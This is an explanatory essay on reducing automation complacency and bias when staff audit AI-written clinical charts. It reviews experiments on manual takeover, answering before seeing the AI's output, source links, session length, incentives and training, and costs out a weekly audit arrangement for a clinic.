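The psychologists who showed in 1993 that people miss the failures of steady automation also tested a remedy. Partway through the experiment, some participants took over the gauges from the automation for ten minutes and then handed them back. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects several of these experiments. In the first 40 minutes, people caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. In the ten minutes after handing the gauges back, they caught about 60%, compared with about 30% for people who had never taken over. The advantage shrank over the rest of the experiment.

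Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better after temporarily doing the task themselves. This was true whether everyone took over at a set time or only those who had been missing too many failures did. Morrison reported that experienced pilots improved too. In another experiment, people took over a second time after 20 more minutes of automation, and their detection of failures stayed above its original level.

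*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), a later experiment with 54 students, gave less encouraging results for repeated five-minute spells of manual control. Students caught more malfunctions while they were in control, but the improvement disappeared once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the groups of nine may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

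Manual work may help by getting people to look at the task again. In a 90-minute experiment by Avril, Cegarra and colleagues, people spent less and less time looking at a task that the automation performed perfectly. Planned periods of manual work greatly reduced this decline.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) offers a theory of why this happens, using a simulated network that learns by changing the strength of its connections. The network reproduces the fall in detection under automation, the smaller fall when reliability varies, and the recovery after people take over. One interpretation is that people who never need to act on a gauge gradually learn not to respond to it, and a period of manual control teaches them to respond again. The model was built to explain known results, which is weaker support than a successful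 new prediction.

An auditor would sometimes receive a chart's source documents without the AI's entries and abstract the facts from scratch. This could restore attention and would also maintain the skill that checking depends on. A full chart might take 36 minutes, if it takes as long as extracting data from a research paper, but abstracting just the drugs, allergies and main diagnoses might take about ten. Auditors may gain less than the people in the simulator did, because auditors already have to open each chart and make a decision about it.

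In preliminary results that Morrison includes, people performed worse the more often a task switched between manual and automatic control. Giving an auditor one chart to abstract by hand at the start of a session would avoid constant switching.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A wrong AI suggestion can mislead even an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

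One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) tested it in radiology. People who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no longer overall.

Rejecting correct advice can harm a patient in diagnosis, but it does less harm in a chart audit, where a disagreement only sends someone back to the source. People who had answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which is another reason to have a second person settle mismatches. The method may also take extra time in a chart audit. A radiologist has to study the image either way, but a chart auditor who answers first has to find a fact without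 the AI's entry, which might have pointed to it.

Results for other forms of forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of forcing failed, particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. The steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. Frustrated auditors may try to get around the step, for example by typing a token answer to reveal the AI's.

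The closest test with medical notes found little change in their quality. Talwalkar (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, studied 47 first-year medical students at Yale who wrote up a simulated consultation and then revised their notes after seeing an AI scribe's version. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored ten parts of each note. The only notable change was in the description of the patient's main complaint, which was fully acceptable in 21 notes before revision and 16 after (p = 0.05). The AI had included the duration of the symptoms in that description in only eight of its 47 notes, and some students probably copied its brevity.

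Every student wrote first, so the study can't show whether writing first protected them from the AI's mistakes. They also had up to two days for each version, and most of their original notes were already good. Still, the result shows that, as with double entry, someone who has reached a good answer independently can replace it with a worse one, so the software should keep the first answer.

To use this method, an auditor would need to write only the short list of facts suggested earlier as a substitute for double entry, rather than a whole note. When checking a billing code, the auditor could choose a code before seeing the AI's suggestion.

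### Links from each statement to its source

Many AI tools link each statement to the passage it came from, and an AI scribe could link a sentence to the matching seconds of audio. These links save searching, but tests of whether they help people catch more errors in charts are lacking. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on AI explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

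A link can meet that condition for a dose, because reading one line of a transcript is much quicker than searching all of it. A diagnosis code may depend on findings spread over several documents, so checking it properly can take almost as long as assigning it. A single link would then make the check easy but incomplete. Listing each finding that supports the code, with its own link, would be better. *AI Watchdog* describes a similar design for data analysis that made the AI's work easier for people to verify by splitting it into separate steps and assumptions.

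Links could also increase confidence without improving accuracy, as the redesigned display for web agents did when people missed an error. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. An auditor who sees a link beside every entry may assume that the entries are well supported and open none of the links.

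The software could show the passage first and reveal the AI's entry only after the auditor has answered. This would save time, as a link does, and let the auditor judge before seeing the AI's entry, although the AI would still choose the passage.

Links can't reveal omissions. To help auditors find them, the software could display the source and shade every passage the AI used. If a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the AI left it out, the patient's sentence about it would stay unshaded. Most of an ordinary conversation would also stay unshaded, so the auditor would still have to read the unshaded parts.

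### Shorter sessions and protected time

Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *Designing for human attention* that nobody can sustain perfect attention, however skilled or motivated. Elite soldiers can't stay highly vigilant indefinitely even after intensive training, and lifeguards in complex conditions began to miss more within five minutes. Attention can recover quickly after a brief break, which is why air traffic control already requires breaks.

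Sharpe and Tyndall attribute these limits to biology, but one study they cite suggests that willingness matters too. When people learned late in a session that the time remaining depended on their performance, their accuracy returned to its initial level. A clinic could use this by letting auditors stop after a fixed set of charts. It would need to check the quality of their work, because otherwise they could finish sooner by skimming.

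The evidence doesn't give an ideal length for an audit session. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes in the three-task simulator and much later in the radar experiment. In both, people watched for events they would miss if they looked away. A chart stays on the screen, so auditors may stay attentive for longer. Breaks help only with errors that people miss because they are tired, and a rested auditor who doesn't open the source will still approve a plausible wrong date.

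Protecting audit time from other duties has stronger support, because people in the 1993 experiments caught nearly all the failures when they had no other task. Short interruptions may matter less than competing tasks, since they made no detectable difference in the rail experiment. In a clinic, protecting audit time would mean taking auditors off the phones for the whole session. Someone else would have to answer the phones, which would take staff time even if the audit itself took no longer.

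Rotation could reduce fatigue and loss of skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It is a position paper, so this is a proposal based on earlier research, not a finding. But rotation requires more trained auditors, and each gets less practice with any one kind of chart.

### Reviewers who gain nothing by approving

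The same paper recommends that reviewers not benefit when AI output passes, and that employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny. A doctor who signs a note can move on to the next patient, and a billing department may earn more from a code that is too high. An auditor who belongs to neither group has less reason to let an error through. A small practice may have no such person, but two practices could audit each other's charts if they arranged suitable privacy protection.

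There is little direct evidence for separating these roles, but there is some for making people accountable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. What people are accountable for also matters, because a measure of speed like Cigna's gives them no reason to check more.

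Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask AI developers to explain their AI-written work without help from AI. If the developers can't, the work stops until they can. A clinic could try a smaller version, in which a supervisor picks a chart the auditor has approved and asks the auditor to show where each important fact appears in the source documents. This would take a few minutes and quickly expose someone who approves charts without opening those documents.

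Managers could also look for very short review times. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that measures lose their value once they become targets. An auditor who knows that the clinic tracks review time can leave the chart open longer.

### Training and warnings

A general instruction to watch for mistakes is easy to give, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Letting people see the automation fail during training seems to work better. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. The effect may wear off, as the study of coding agents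 suggested, so a clinic would do better to expose staff to failures repeatedly than to rely on one training day.

The sepsis review recommends simulations in which clinicians receive deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and pause when the AI disagrees with what they see at the bedside. Training for chart auditors could use real errors from the clinic's software, including plausible but wrong dates and missing allergies. Unlike a reminder to stay alert, this would also teach auditors where to look.

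Specific warnings can help more than general ones. In the trial of ChatGPT's diagnostic advice, doctors reasoned better when they saw an accuracy rating for each case. A clinic could similarly tell auditors when an update changes how the scribe handles medication lists. If every chart carried a warning, the warnings would soon stop being informative.

### One arrangement for the clinic

The clinic with 2,000 charts a week could combine these changes in audit sessions of about 45 minutes. Three auditors would each do three sessions a day, with other work or a break in between. None of them would audit notes they had written or signed, and nobody would expect them to answer the phone during a session. Each session would have three steps:

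1. The auditor abstracts the drugs, allergies and main diagnoses of one chart by hand, which takes ten minutes.
2. For each of six other charts, the auditor lists the important facts from the source before opening the AI's entries. This takes six minutes a chart.
3. The software saves the auditor's list and shows the differences. Another auditor later settles them by going back to the source.

In the second step, 45 sessions a week would cover 270 charts, made up of all 200 in the riskiest tenth, 65 chosen at random from the rest and five test charts with planted errors.

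| Weekly work | Staff hours | Wrong charts included | Wrong charts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 partial charts abstracted by hand | 7.5 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 200 charts from the riskiest tenth | 20 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 65 random charts from the rest | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 charts with planted errors | 0.5 | – | – |
| Settling differences, preparing tests and giving feedback | 3.5 | – | – |
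| Total | 38 | 12.3 | 8.6 |

On average, 11.4 of the week's 20 wrong charts would escape. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- As in earlier examples, 1% of charts are wrong and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of them.
- Auditors catch 70% of the errors in the charts they review. This is close to the 67% that physicists caught in mock radiotherapy charts, but nobody has tested this combination of methods.
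- Reviewing a chart takes six minutes and the partial abstraction takes ten. Both are guesses that the clinic should replace with its own timings.
- Auditors find about four differences for every real error, as in the audit of infants' charts, and settling each takes four minutes. That uses about 2.3 of the last 3.5 hours.

The next table shows what happens if some of these assumptions are wrong, and compares the arrangement with simpler ones.

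| Arrangement | Staff hours a week | Escaped errors a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random charts, three minutes each, 40% caught | 5 | 19.6 |
| New sessions, 70% caught | 38 | 11.4 |
| New sessions, but only 40% caught | 38 | 15.1 |
| New sessions, 70% caught, but errors spread evenly across charts | 38 | 18.1 |
| All 2,000 charts, three minutes each, 40% caught | 100 | 12.0 |

The new sessions would leave about as many errors as a hurried review of every chart, in well under half the time. Most of that advantage comes from knowing which charts are likely to have errors. If the list of risky charts is no better than a random selection, staff would correct only about two errors a week in 38 hours of careful work.

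The clinic could also spend the same 38 hours on quick checks. At three minutes per chart, auditors could read 760 charts, including all 200 risky ones. If they caught 40% of the errors, they would correct 5.8 a week. The slower sessions correct more only if they raise the catch rate above about 47%. Below that, their remaining benefits would be to preserve auditors' skills and give a less biased estimate of the error rate.

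Thirty-eight hours is about one full-time job, and many clinics won't have that much staff time. With the original five hours, auditors could still list the facts first for 40 risky charts and ten random ones. At a 70% catch rate, they would correct about 1.7 errors a week instead of 0.4, and 18.3 would escape. They would have no time for hand abstraction or planted errors, so the clinic wouldn't know whether they were catching 70%.

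A clinic that has the resources for the full arrangement could first test it by randomly assigning half the sessions to the new method and half to ordinary visual checking. With five planted errors a week in total, each method would have about 50 results after 20 weeks. If staff caught 40% of the errors with one method and 70% with the other, the difference would be clear by then, but a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance.
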